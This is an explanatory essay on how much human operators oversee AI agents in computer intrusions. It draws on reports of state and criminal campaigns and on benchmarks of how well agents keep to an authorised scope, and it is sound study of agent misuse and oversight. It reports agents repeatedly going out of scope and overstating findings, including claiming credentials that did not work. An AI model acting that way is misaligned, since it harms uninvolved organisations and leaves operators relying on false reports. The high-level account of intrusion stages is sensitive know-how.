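# Human-on-the-loop control in AI-assisted intrusion operations

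## What it means to be in, on or out of the loop during an intrusion

In human-on-the-loop control, an automated system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. It also fits computer intrusions in which an *agent*, an AI model that plans steps and carries them out with software tools, does most of the work of breaking into a network. The person who directs the intrusion is the *operator*. Operators include criminals, people who work for state services, and authorised testers hired by a network's owner to attack it and report what they find. All of them have to choose which decisions to keep and which to leave to the agent.

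In a hypothetical case, an operator uses an agent to break into a freight company's network and copy its customer records, and wants to approve each step. The agent lists the company's internet-facing machines, then waits until the operator reads the list and tells it to continue. It finds a vulnerable server and waits overnight for approval. Once inside the network, it finds a password that would open the customer database and stops again. The job takes four days, most of them spent waiting for the operator. If the operator had fallen ill on the second day, the agent would not have copied the records.

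Suppose the operator watches instead. The agent lists the machines, picks the server, gets in, finds the password and opens the database, writing a line to a log at each step. The operator has the log open and can halt the agent at any step. Copying begins after fifty minutes. By then the operator has read perhaps a third of the log and objected to nothing, and was on the phone when the agent chose the server. The company loses the same records as in the four-day version, but an operator's inattention, which would have stopped that theft, lets this one continue.

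### Where the terms come from

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic calling for a ban on "killer robots", classifies robotic weapons by how much a person is involved. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input.

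The definitions carry over to intrusions with little change. With a *human in the loop*, the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. With a *human out of the loop*, the agent acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. The operator who took four days was in the loop, the operator with the log window was on the loop, and an operator who started the agent and went to bed would have been out of the loop.

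These terms were ambiguous. Human Rights Watch counted certain on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the person might as well have been absent. Even a defender of such weapons, the US Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, had written that oversight would not work if the person were "merely a rubber stamp". Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matched its terms to those of a US directive, which calls the on-the-loop kind a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and classes it, along with unsupervised weapons, as an "autonomous weapon system". One person could therefore call a weapon autonomous while another said it was under human control, and both would be using an official definition.

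Reports on intrusions use these terms just as loosely. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on people it caught misusing its AI model Claude, describes a set of largely automated operations in which humans "remained in the loop" by setting targets and reviewing exfiltration, the copying of data out of a victim's systems. By the definitions above, those operators were in the loop for two decisions, but it is unclear from the phrase whether they were in, on or out of the loop for the others.

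### Consent and exception

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had already made a similar distinction for cockpits. Under *management by consent*, the automation acts only once the pilot agrees, while under *management by exception* it acts unless the pilot objects. Both can exist in one aircraft. The Airbus A320 did not begin its programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it, but flight computers of that generation flew the rest of a route as programmed unless someone changed the instructions.

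If a pilot is distracted, asleep or undecided, the machine halts under consent but continues under exception. In the loop corresponds to consent and on the loop to exception. This difference is probably the most useful thing to remember about the two terms, because operators stay silent much more often than they refuse.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and the reason pilots cited most was control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point. These results are self-reported, and they come from people who would be on board when the automation went wrong. Speed and workload also push the operator of an intrusion towards exception, but the operator lacks the pilots' personal stake because the harm falls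 on somebody else's network.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields, whose meanings have since merged. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human's responses are used to train the model further. An intrusion operator's role is fairly close to the one in autonomous weapons, but readers tend to assume the aviation meaning and find "a human approved it" reassuring.

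### The stages of an intrusion

In these definitions, a weapon has two tasks, selecting a target and delivering force. An intrusion has hundreds of steps, most of them harmless on their own. Security specialists group these steps into stages, using standard schemes such as MITRE ATT&CK and the Cyber Kill Chain.

Someone first chooses a target. During reconnaissance, the agent gathers whatever an outsider can learn about the organisation and its machines, and looks for a weakness. Exploitation means using that weakness to get in. The first foothold is seldom worth much, so the agent tries to gain more rights on that system (*privilege escalation*) and to reach other systems in the same network (*lateral movement*), often with passwords or keys it has found on the way. Then it collects data and copies it out. The outcome depends on who sent the agent: a demand for payment, a sale, an intelligence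 file, quiet access for later use, or, for an authorised tester, a report to the client.

In practice the order is looser, because each newly reached machine needs a small reconnaissance of its own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) divides one state-sponsored campaign into six phases along much the same lines, the last of which is documentation. Claude kept running records of what it had found and taken, so that operators could hand off the work or resume it after a break.

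Intrusion operations have long used automation. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), agents add the ability to revise a course of action as results come in. Earlier tools mostly ran predefined workflows, and people had to update the rules by hand. A conventional scanner could collect many facts about a network, but a person then had to decide what to do about them.

### One campaign, several loops

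*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A conventional scanner, for example, is highly automatic in gathering information but barely automatic in deciding what to do. A machine's autonomy therefore has to be described separately for each function, and in an intrusion the levels can change from stage to stage.

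Suppose the freight-company operator mixes the three arrangements. Nobody watches the scanning, the operator watches the exploitation and can interrupt it, and no data leaves unless the operator approves it.

| | Scanning: out of the loop | Exploitation: on the loop | Data theft: in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Analysing it | Agent | Agent | Agent, which writes a summary for the operator |
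| Deciding | Agent | Agent, unless the operator objects | Operator |
| Acting | Agent | Agent, until the operator halts it | Agent, after a yes |

Labels such as "human-on-the-loop" describe individual decisions, so no single label fits this whole campaign. The table also shows that the operator does little in the upper two rows, even where the operator decides. Someone who approves the theft is relying on the agent's account of what there is to steal, and that account can be wrong. In the campaign that Anthropic labels GTG-1002, described in the 2025 report, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work.

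Real operations mix these positions. In GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, Anthropic found a person making each targeting decision while Claude ran commands inside victims' networks. ("GTG" and a number is Anthropic's label for a group it found misusing its models.) The same actor also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and harvested victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, carried out exploitation both with and without human direction. In one workflow, a person directed the agents target by target, and in another, agents tested and exploited live web applications unsupervised. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had seen, so they show that such mixtures exist but not how common they are.

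Writers on the design of authorised testing have reached the same view. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), a guide to an open-source framework for security-testing agents, uses a six-level scale that treats planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating separately. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, goes further by making the person's position depend on the system being tested. Ghanem would let an agent run exploits against an isolated replica of a system with a person on the loop. For live production systems, Ghanem wants a person in the loop, explicit authorisation for each target, a time limit and somebody present who has the authority to halt the test. Ghanem also thinks that most disputes about "human oversight" are about which of these two positions the speaker means, which seems right.

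*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) gives each system a single autonomy score and places 39 of 47 offensive agent systems at Level 3. It finds that offensive systems largely run without human approval, whereas defensive systems more often keep a checkpoint. But the offensive agents often work in sandboxes, sealed test environments where a bad decision harms nobody. The count is therefore good evidence of how researchers build such agents, but weak evidence of how operators behave when they have a real victim and something to lose.

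### Lead agents and sub-agents

Larger operations also divide the labour among agents. A *lead agent* breaks the operator's goal into small jobs and gives each one to a *sub-agent*, another instance of a model. One job might be to find out which of forty machines respond. The sub-agents work at the same time and return their results to the lead agent, which merges them, drops what failed and issues the next round of jobs. The lead agent carries on without stopping unless it reaches a decision the operator has reserved. It then writes a summary and waits for a person to say yes or no. This stopping point is called an *approval gate*.

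Anthropic describes the arrangement in GTG-10007, an espionage operation whose Chinese-speaking operators included two undergraduates. A lead agent divided reconnaissance and post-intrusion work among many sub-agents running in parallel. The group stored its target lists, stolen credentials and *standing instructions* (limits, goals and permissions that an operator writes before a run and the agent applies without asking again), so each session began with what earlier sessions had accumulated. Some of the group's intelligence collection and vulnerability research kept running while the operators were away.

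Sub-agents add more loops, most of which contain no person. When a lead agent accepts one sub-agent's finding and sends another to act on it, the lead agent has approved that step and no human has. The operator usually sees only the final summary. Mitchell and colleagues, who write about AI agents in general, point out that exchanges between planning, executing and evaluating models can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output, and that agents under a common orchestrator sometimes fail to pass on what another agent needs. An operator who is in the loop for the lead agent's proposal can still be out of the loop for everything the sub-agents did to produce it.

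### What operators want from oversight

In ordinary software work, people require approval where a mistake would do harm. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of the agent loops in a public collection, concentrated on actions that were destructive, financial, external or in production. Intrusion operators seem to follow the same rule, but they are concerned about different mistakes. According to Anthropic, they have kept "the decisions that matter most to them", such as selecting targets, making money from what the agents find, and reviewing results.

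For authorised testers, the main risk is that the agent acts outside the contract. The client has agreed to an attack within a *scope*, which sets the organisations and systems the agent may touch and the actions it may take. If the agent strays onto a supplier's server, the tester no longer has permission and may be breaking the law. The client is both the customer and the target, so keeping it safe is mostly in the tester's interest, but the tester's habits can still put it at risk. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that testers increasingly leave critical decisions to the agent, even though some frameworks offer a human in the loop by design. The paper does not measure how often testers do this.

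State services also want results, usually information, and they want to avoid being noticed. In GTG-20006, the operators had agents check whether security products were detecting their tools, and stepped in themselves mainly to refine the workflows. Much of the monitoring was therefore automated and aimed at keeping the operation secret. A state service also has reason to limit escalation, since a foreign government may treat a damaged ministry network very differently from a copied mailbox. This is an inference from what such a service stands to lose; the published cases document concern for secrecy much better than any concern for restraint.

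Criminals want money and can be casual about almost all the steps to getting it. The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, often gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and left the specifics to it. Anthropic writes that very often the operator may not have understood the victim's systems directly. Such an operator can still judge whether the stolen data is worth a ransom demand, but has little basis for judging whether a given step will break something the victim depends on.

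Having a person in the loop of a criminal or state intrusion gives the victim no particular protection, and a closely supervised intrusion can be worse than an unattended one. In several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's 2026 report, a human directed every step of the operation.

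## Choosing targets and setting limits in advance

An intrusion begins with the choice of a victim, which is one of the decisions Anthropic found operators still making. Operators can choose in at least four ways, which leave very different amounts for the agent to decide. The operator in the freight-company example could have used any of them.

### Four ways to choose a target

The operator can choose which organisation the agent attacks by naming a company. This doesn't specify which of the company's machines to attack, or whether a server that a supplier runs for the company is included. Anthropic reported in 2025 that GTG-1002's operators chose targets this way, entering a target before Claude began its reconnaissance.

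The operator can also ask the agent for a list of promising freight companies and approve each entry. A person then approves every victim, but relies on the agent's descriptions and never sees the firms it left out. If the agent lists a hospital's delivery arm as a freight company, the operator will probably approve it as one. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a small version of this when they gave twenty security testers an agent for eight hours. The agent reported machines it had found and steps it might take, and the testers often responded by picking the next target.

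When an operator specifies targets by category, such as "freight companies in the Baltic states", the operator chooses the kind of victim but may never see the names. The agent decides which companies belong to the category, in what order to attack them and when it has found enough.

Alternatively, the operator can set little more than a goal and let the agent attack whichever organisations it finds vulnerable.

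Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, published the clearest example of this in July 2026. A Chinese-speaking operator gave an agent an initial task. The agent tried one software product, found 84 installations, made no progress and decided the product wasn't worth more effort. It then compared how widely ten software families were used and chose another, with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about a hundred of those, probed roughly forty, found three running vulnerable versions and failed to break into any of them.

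Unit 42 recovered no operator input after the initial task. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary by a university security centre, reports that the operator sent one instruction and walked away. That may be true, but the recovered log breaks off partway, so it isn't enough to confirm this. The summary is more convincing on why such an operator might not bother to choose targets. A human attacker has to decide whether a small college is worth an afternoon's work, but an agent can do that work without taking up the operator's time. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a similar system, exploit_agent, which derives its attacks from newly patched software and launches them with no person in the loop.

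The operator in Unit 42's case used two methods of selecting targets at once, and cared who some of the victims were. The operator targeted a government body in Malaysia by hand over several days and took more care to stay anonymous on later attempts.

### GTG-20006 and GTG-10007

Two espionage operations in Anthropic's 2026 report show how differently state-style operators can handle the choice.

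In the Russian operation GTG-20006, a person made each targeting decision. Anthropic counted more than twenty organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations. Most were ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks or defence companies, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and military drone suppliers came up repeatedly. Anthropic also identified clear exceptions to this pattern, such as a government technology authority in North Africa.

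Agents did much of the remaining work. They used public information to build target lists for phishing (tricking people into giving up access), set up the servers, sent the emails and tracked which ones succeeded. In the phishing operation, the person stepped in mainly to edit the instruction files that drove these workflows. Anthropic does not explain how agents could build target lists while a person made every targeting decision. Perhaps the person picked the organisation and the agents worked out whom to email there.

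Editing an instruction file is an unusual form of supervision because it changes every later run without the operator approving any particular action. For example, an operator who edits the file so that agents write to junior staff instead of senior staff redirects hundreds of emails without reading any of them.

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group in Hunan, chose its targets by category. Its reconnaissance began with scan lists that covered whole industries. Agents looked up matching machines, identified the software on them and checked possible entry points against known weaknesses. The findings went into a saved project memory and enlarged the target set for the next sweep. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including several government agencies and organisations in education, energy and health care. In a process like this, a person can pick an industry without choosing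 each organisation in it, because what the agents find while examining some targets can lead them to others.

The group's operators did hands-on work only against victims inside China, while the automated workflows targeted victims worldwide. Yet the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If both statements are right, agents probably took those records with little human help, although Anthropic does not say so. The operator Unit 42 described did the reverse, leaving Chinese machines to the agent and attacking the Malaysian government by hand. Operators' choice of manual targets therefore shows which victims they consider worth their attention, but it is a poor guide to who else is harmed.

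### Standing instructions in place of approvals

The simplest standing instruction is a list of what the agent may access. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reproduces the instructions for an authorised test of a university's computer science networks. They list twelve blocks of network addresses, close to 8,000 addresses in total, and forbid the agent to access anything outside them. They also supply a login for use only within those blocks. The agent could attack any address on the list without separate approval for each one. Criminals also write such lists, and GTG-50020 kept a scope file for each target.

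Other instructions cover when an agent should stop or ask for clarification. *ATOBench* (2026) tests how security-testing agents check their findings when a target's responses mislead them. Its standing rules forbid destructive actions and bulk copying of data. The agent must not stop merely because the target's own pages describe the system as secure or already assessed. It must also treat the scope in its prompt as final and not ask for clarification. That last rule makes sense in a benchmark, where nobody is available to answer, but in a test of a real company it would leave the agent to resolve every ambiguity alone.

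A rule like that can also work against criminal operators. According to Acronis' *BOSSAI*, the operator behind a system of that name told agents not to bother the operator, and the agents skipped a Honduran military base as out of scope.

Saved campaign memory, like the one GTG-10007 kept between sessions, preserves these instructions for a long time, along with any mistaken entries. If an agent lists a supplier's server under the victim's name in March, an agent reading the file in June has no obvious reason to doubt the entry.

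An instruction can also lose its effect within a single run. Agents working on long jobs replace their earlier context with a shorter version so that they can continue. One tester in a survey by Yu and colleagues reported that safety boundaries may disappear at this point, and that agents sometimes fail to follow them even when they are still present. The problem seems to grow with delegation. Among sixty testers who mostly handed the agent a whole goal, 43.3% named straying from scope or safety limits as one of their most frequent problems, compared with between 5.6% and 25.9% of testers who worked with agents in more limited ways.

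### How well agents keep to a written scope

Yu and colleagues measured this drift directly in an experiment. They paired forty testers by experience and gave one tester in each pair an agent. Everyone had the same network, time and authorised scope, and all twenty testers with an agent began by telling it the scope.

| | Testers with an agent | Testers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Went out of scope at least once | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
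| Out-of-scope attempts, total | 505 | 8 |
| Out-of-scope attempts, median | 5.5 | 0 |
| Had findings on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Four testers made 87.1% of the 505 out-of-scope attempts, so the total exaggerates what was typical. Without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 testers with an agent still went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 without one. Testers with an agent also got further into the network, where there may have been more out-of-scope targets. That can't fully explain the difference, because the same agent running alone never got inside and still made 73 out-of-scope attempts. The researchers chose a model that would seldom interrupt the work for safety reasons, and a more cautious one might have done better.

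Testers restricted or stopped something in 243 of their 1,131 interventions. Most of these restrictions came when a tester interrupted unprompted. Restrictions made up 39.1% of unprompted interventions, but only 6.7% of replies to something the agent had asked or reported. This is a problem for controlling scope with a rule about when the agent must ask, because testers who were asked what to do next mostly gave the agent its next step.

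*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on thirty tasks that they could complete only by going out of scope. In one, the agent had to find out whether an ordinary account could read a restricted help-desk ticket. The only way to read it was to change the ticket's owner, which the rules forbade. The right response was to try the permitted route, fail and stop. The eight models tested stayed in scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of their runs, depending on the model. Overall, they stayed in scope no more often when the rules came in a formal rules-of-engagement document than when they came in a casual message.

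An operator who looked only at the results would have missed most of these violations. In 227 runs, the agent submitted an answer it could have obtained only by breaking the rule. An AI judge that read the full record of actions found 331 more violations, including 46 runs in which the agent broke the rule and obtained the answer but never submitted it. In a check by a human expert, the judge missed no violations but flagged some runs that were within scope, so the true number is probably somewhat lower.

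These tasks are a worst case, because a real test usually offers some permitted way forward. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 648 tasks, each with a permitted way forward and a tempting shortcut that the agent had no permission to use. Agents still took shortcuts, even though no attacker was trying to mislead them and 86.18% of the tasks had at least one run in which an agent succeeded cleanly. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), ordinary pressures led agents to exceed their authority more often (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%).

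Part of the problem is that scope rules can be unclear. Five experts reviewed 100 runs from ScopeBench tasks for violations, and they were unanimous about whether the agent had broken scope in only 68. If specialists with time to think disagree this often, an operator can't expect an agent to judge scope correctly every time.

### One rule applied to forty companies

Suppose a grocery group hires a tester to examine its forty regional companies. The tester writes one standing instruction for all forty runs: "Test all systems belonging to the regional company." Each company has its own website, rents warehouse servers from a cloud provider, and takes orders through a portal that a software firm runs under the company's name. The tester means the website and the warehouse servers, which the group is entitled to have tested. The portal belongs to the software firm, which hasn't agreed to any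 testing.

If an agent takes "belonging to" to cover anything with the company's name on it, it attacks the portal. It then does the same for other companies until it has attacked the software firm's systems forty times, close to the data of the firm's other customers.

An agent that reads the rule too narrowly counts only machines at the company's own addresses and skips the warehouse servers. Forty reports come back with no warehouse problems, and the client takes this as good news. This mistake may be the harder one to catch, since nobody complains about a server the agent skipped.

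People misjudge such cases too, but their mistakes are spread differently. If the tester judges each of the forty portals separately, with a one-in-ten chance of error each time, the expected total is about four mistakes, and probably fewer if the software firm complains after the first. If the agent has the same one-in-ten chance of misreading the rule but applies a single reading throughout, it also averages four mistakes. However, it has a nine-in-ten chance of making none and a one-in-ten chance of getting all forty portals wrong.

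*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) warns that a language model might interpret the same scope pattern differently from one call to the next. It proposes a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same system and passes doubtful cases to a person. In its example, the scope covers all of a company's subdomains except one called "staging", and the agent finds "internal-staging". The check might put the probability that this subdomain is in scope at 0.55, which is close to even, so a person decides.

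That would help with cases the check marks as doubtful. But if it rates the portal as belonging to the grocery company with high confidence, it will repeat that result forty times without alerting the tester. A simpler precaution is to run one company, read what the agent touched, and only then start the other thirty-nine. This requires one approval from the tester. A criminal with the same rule has less reason to do this, since the software firm would be another victim.

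### Whether choosing the target amounts to control

There is a good case that whoever chooses the target controls the operation, however much the agent does afterwards. The choice of target determines who is harmed, which matters more to the victim than who picked the server or the password. GTG-20006's agents did a great deal unattended, but they targeted Ukrainian officials because a person wanted them to. Choosing targets also works as a veto, because an organisation that nobody selects is left alone. When the operator in Unit 42's case stopped choosing, the agent's targets became indiscriminate, which suggests that the operator's choices had been restricting them.

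The argument holds only if the harm stays with the chosen target, but it often spreads. GTG-20006 compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels in order to reach its targets indirectly. The group sent connected guests' traffic and device identifiers to its own servers and used stolen guest information to focus further targeting. A person presumably chose the Wi-Fi companies, but nobody chose the guests individually, and many of them may have had no connection with Ukraine.

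Breaching one company can expose data belonging to its customers. An affiliate of ShinyHunters breached an online software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

An operator who chooses an organisation as a target may not know which systems it includes. In a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, agents mapped 21 connected government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. An operator who picked "the government" at the start probably could not have listed those systems. The attackers then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*. Neither account makes clear whether a person or an agent picked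 these later victims. Authorised work can also spread to other organisations. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation got into the AI platform Hugging Face and other companies' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Naming a supplier as the target at the start does not give the operator enough control over an agent that goes on to reach the supplier's customers. Control also requires that the operator can still stop or redirect the agent, so the operator has to learn that it has reached somebody new in time to intervene. A defender of the claim could answer that anyone who knowingly breaks into a supplier has chosen its customers as well, and this seems right about blame. The ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to specialise in reaching customers through their suppliers, and could hardly claim that the 200 organisations were a surprise.

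So the claim is too strong in general. It is nearly true when the standing instructions require the agent to stop at the edge of the chosen organisation and the agent obeys them. The experiments on scope give plenty of reason to doubt that the agent will obey, and a criminal who profits from the intrusion spreading has no reason to write such an instruction.

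## Authorising exploitation and wider access

After choosing a target, an operator has to decide when the agent may break in and how far it may go once inside. The fullest public account of people making these decisions concerns GTG-1002, a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

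### Five decisions in GTG-1002

The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework tracked each attack, divided it into small technical jobs for Claude sub-agents and collected the results. Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. In its full report, it describes five kinds of decision, which is consistent with that estimate.

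The operators' first decision was to enter a target. Claude then did the reconnaissance with almost no guidance, working on several targets at once and keeping a separate record for each.

The next decision was whether to exploit what Claude had found. Claude identified a weakness, wrote an exploit for it, checked that it worked and wrote up the results. An operator reviewed the write-up and approved using the exploit. Claude then broke in and started exploring the internal systems.

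Inside the network, Claude collected credentials and worked out which systems they opened. Operators reviewed the credentials and authorised their use for lateral movement. They also authorised access to particularly sensitive systems, although Anthropic doesn't explain which systems counted as sensitive, or whether a person or Claude decided that. Finally, the operators decided how much data to take and what to keep.

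Anthropic gives timings for two examples.

| Example | Claude's work | Operator's work | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved exploitation |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved the final choice of data |

At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator contributed about 4% of the combined time in the first example and about 5% in the second. Anthropic puts the human share of effort across the whole campaign higher, at 10 to 20%. The examples' shares may be lower because they leave out work such as choosing targets and building the framework. But Anthropic doesn't define "effort", so the two sets of numbers may measure different things.

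The approvals seem to have been short. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that operators said things like "Yes, continue", "Don't continue" and "are you sure?", according to Technology Magazine (2026). Klein was probably paraphrasing, but these examples suggest that operators sometimes refused and sometimes doubted Claude's findings. They had reason to doubt them, since some were made up.

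Anthropic regarded those inventions as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. GTG-1002's operators may therefore have kept some approvals because they couldn't trust the agent's work, whether or not they wanted to hold it back. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on an enterprise network in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites this result as a sign of how quickly models' attack abilities have grown. An operator with such a model has less need to approve each stage just to keep the attack on track.

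### How Anthropic inferred the human role

Anthropic could see Claude's inputs and outputs. It concluded from the operation's pace, request volume and pattern of activity that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, too fast for a person to have read and approved each one. Anthropic first published this as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it a day later, but Technology Magazine still printed the higher rate in January. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

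This is strong evidence that nobody approved individual requests, but much weaker evidence about what the operators did at the approval gates, because most of that happened away from Claude. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the operators' minutes. They may be the gaps between Claude's reports and the operators' replies, which wouldn't show how long an operator spent reading a report.

It is also unclear whether the operators were on or out of the loop between the gates. Claude's records would look the same whether or not an operator was watching its output, unless someone interrupted.

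Anthropic's account isn't entirely consistent about where human approval was required. In one passage, the framework "autonomously progressed" from reconnaissance through initial access to data theft. In another, people approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and made the final decisions about data. Perhaps the software ran the sequence and paused where the operators had told it to, or some intrusions required fewer approvals than others. The evidence for the later approvals also comes from few cases, since most of the thirty or so attacks never got far enough to need them.

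Evidence suggests that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams once the first intrusions had met their intelligence goals. If those teams worked without Claude, their operators may have approved further actions that Anthropic could not see.

### What Claude had done before each approval

In GTG-1002, Claude had already done more than observe the target by the time an operator approved exploitation, though the approval implied otherwise. At later approval gates, it had also already done more than the approval implied.

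| Approval | What Claude had already done | What the operator could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Scanned the target, written an exploit and tested that it worked | Whether to use the exploit to get in |
| Use of stolen credentials | Collected the credentials and tried them on internal systems | Whether to move through the network with them |
| Data to take | Logged in to the database, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results | What to take further or keep |

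Testing an exploit means sending something to the victim's system and seeing how it responds. The test may do no damage, but it can make a fragile system fail, and the victim has not agreed to either outcome. The approval still mattered, because an operator who refused at this point would have left Claude outside the network, with a working exploit that nobody had used to get in.

The approval for credentials is harder to make sense of. Anthropic writes that Claude autonomously tested credentials and determined which services they opened, but also that people authorised the use of those credentials for lateral movement. Testing a password usually means trying to log in with it. Both statements can be true if a login that only checks a password doesn't count as using it, although a successful test is already unauthorised access to the targeted company's system.

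According to Anthropic, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also tested everything they found, sometimes against live systems, before using or selling it. A password that may have expired isn't worth much to a buyer, or to an operator deciding where to go next.

The operator's approval came even later at the data gate. In the database example, all nine of Claude's listed steps come before the operator's review, including downloading the complete results to a "local system". If that was a machine inside the victim's network, the operator could still stop the data from leaving. If it was the attackers' own machine, the data had already been stolen and the operator was deciding what to keep. Anthropic describes the decision as covering both the scope of exfiltration and retention, so the operator may have been doing some of both. In either case, Claude had already created the hidden account,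 and refusing to take the data would not by itself have removed it.

The operators built the framework and knew what it did before it stopped for approval. In that sense they had authorised the testing, the trial logins and the first download in advance, for every target at once, and it is fair to describe them as responsible for those steps. But the framework made first contact with each victim under standing instructions, and the approval gates applied only to what followed.

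Moving the gates earlier would mean that the operator decides with less information. Suppose the agent in the freight-company intrusion finds a password and asks to try it. The operator doesn't know whether the password works, whose it is or what it opens, and so has little basis for saying no. If the agent tries it first, it can report that the password belongs to a dispatcher and opens the customer database. The operator can then make an informed choice, but the agent has already been inside. The same problem arises with an untested exploit or an unread database. I doubt that any placement of the gate gives an operator full information before the victim is affected.

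### Why wider access is hard to gate

Breaking in has a fairly clear boundary, since it takes the agent from outside the network to inside. Privilege escalation and lateral movement consist of many small steps, each of which can make several more possible.

Suppose the freight company's booking server holds a settings file with a password in it. The password opens a shared folder, where a note names a maintenance account that controls six other machines. On one of them, an employee's saved login gives access to the customer database. The agent has gone from one server to the company's most valuable records in four moves. The maintenance account was the important find in hindsight, but when the agent came across it, it was one line among hundreds in a folder of old notes.

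Anthropic reports that in GTG-10007's intrusions inside China, once Claude had access to an internal network, it surveyed the machines, gained further rights partly by reusing credentials, collected more credentials and data, and used what it had found to move to the next machine. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, a single stolen developer token led to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

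An operator could ask to approve every credential before the agent uses it, but there would soon be too many to review. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over forty corporate customers, in about 34 hours. Approving each set separately would have required about one decision a minute throughout that time, and the operator would have stopped reading the requests long before the end.

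Requiring approval for each new machine would produce fewer requests. But one administrative account may open fifty machines at once. The operator then has to either review fifty requests, which is again too many, or approve them all together without knowing what is on forty-nine of the machines.

A gate set at a certain level of rights has a different weakness, because an agent can combine accounts that each fall below that level. One ordinary account might be able to read the freight company's backups, while another holds the key that decrypts them. Neither account has administrator rights, so neither triggers a gate set at administrator level, but together they give the agent a copy of nearly all the company's data. When sub-agents work in parallel, one may find the first account and another the second, and only the lead agent can detect what the two allow together.

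GTG-1002's operators required their own approval for access to particularly sensitive systems. This is probably the most workable approach, since it directs the operator's attention to where a mistake matters most. However, it depends on somebody recognising a sensitive system beforehand. An operator attacking an unfamiliar company usually can't list its important machines, so the agent has to judge which ones need approval. If the agent mistakes the backup server for an ordinary file store, it continues without asking, and the operator never learns that approval was needed.

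Authorised testers can do better here because, unlike state and criminal operators, they can ask a client who knows the network. Before the test begins, the freight company can list the database, the backup server and the machine that controls the warehouse doors. It can also tell the tester to stop whenever the agent gains control of more than, say, five new machines, which would catch some of the cases the list misses.

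### One actor with two ways of exploiting

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal actor that exploited systems both with and without human direction, first attacked hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The actor then targeted AI companies. It tricked an AI vendor's automated evaluation system into revealing the credentials it held, including production keys for several AI providers. The actor used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and to attack unrelated targets.

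Anthropic reports that in the human-directed workflow, each target's scope file launched parallel reconnaissance and exploitation agents. The workflow then retested their findings for working access, added the confirmed ones to a running report and moved on to the next target.

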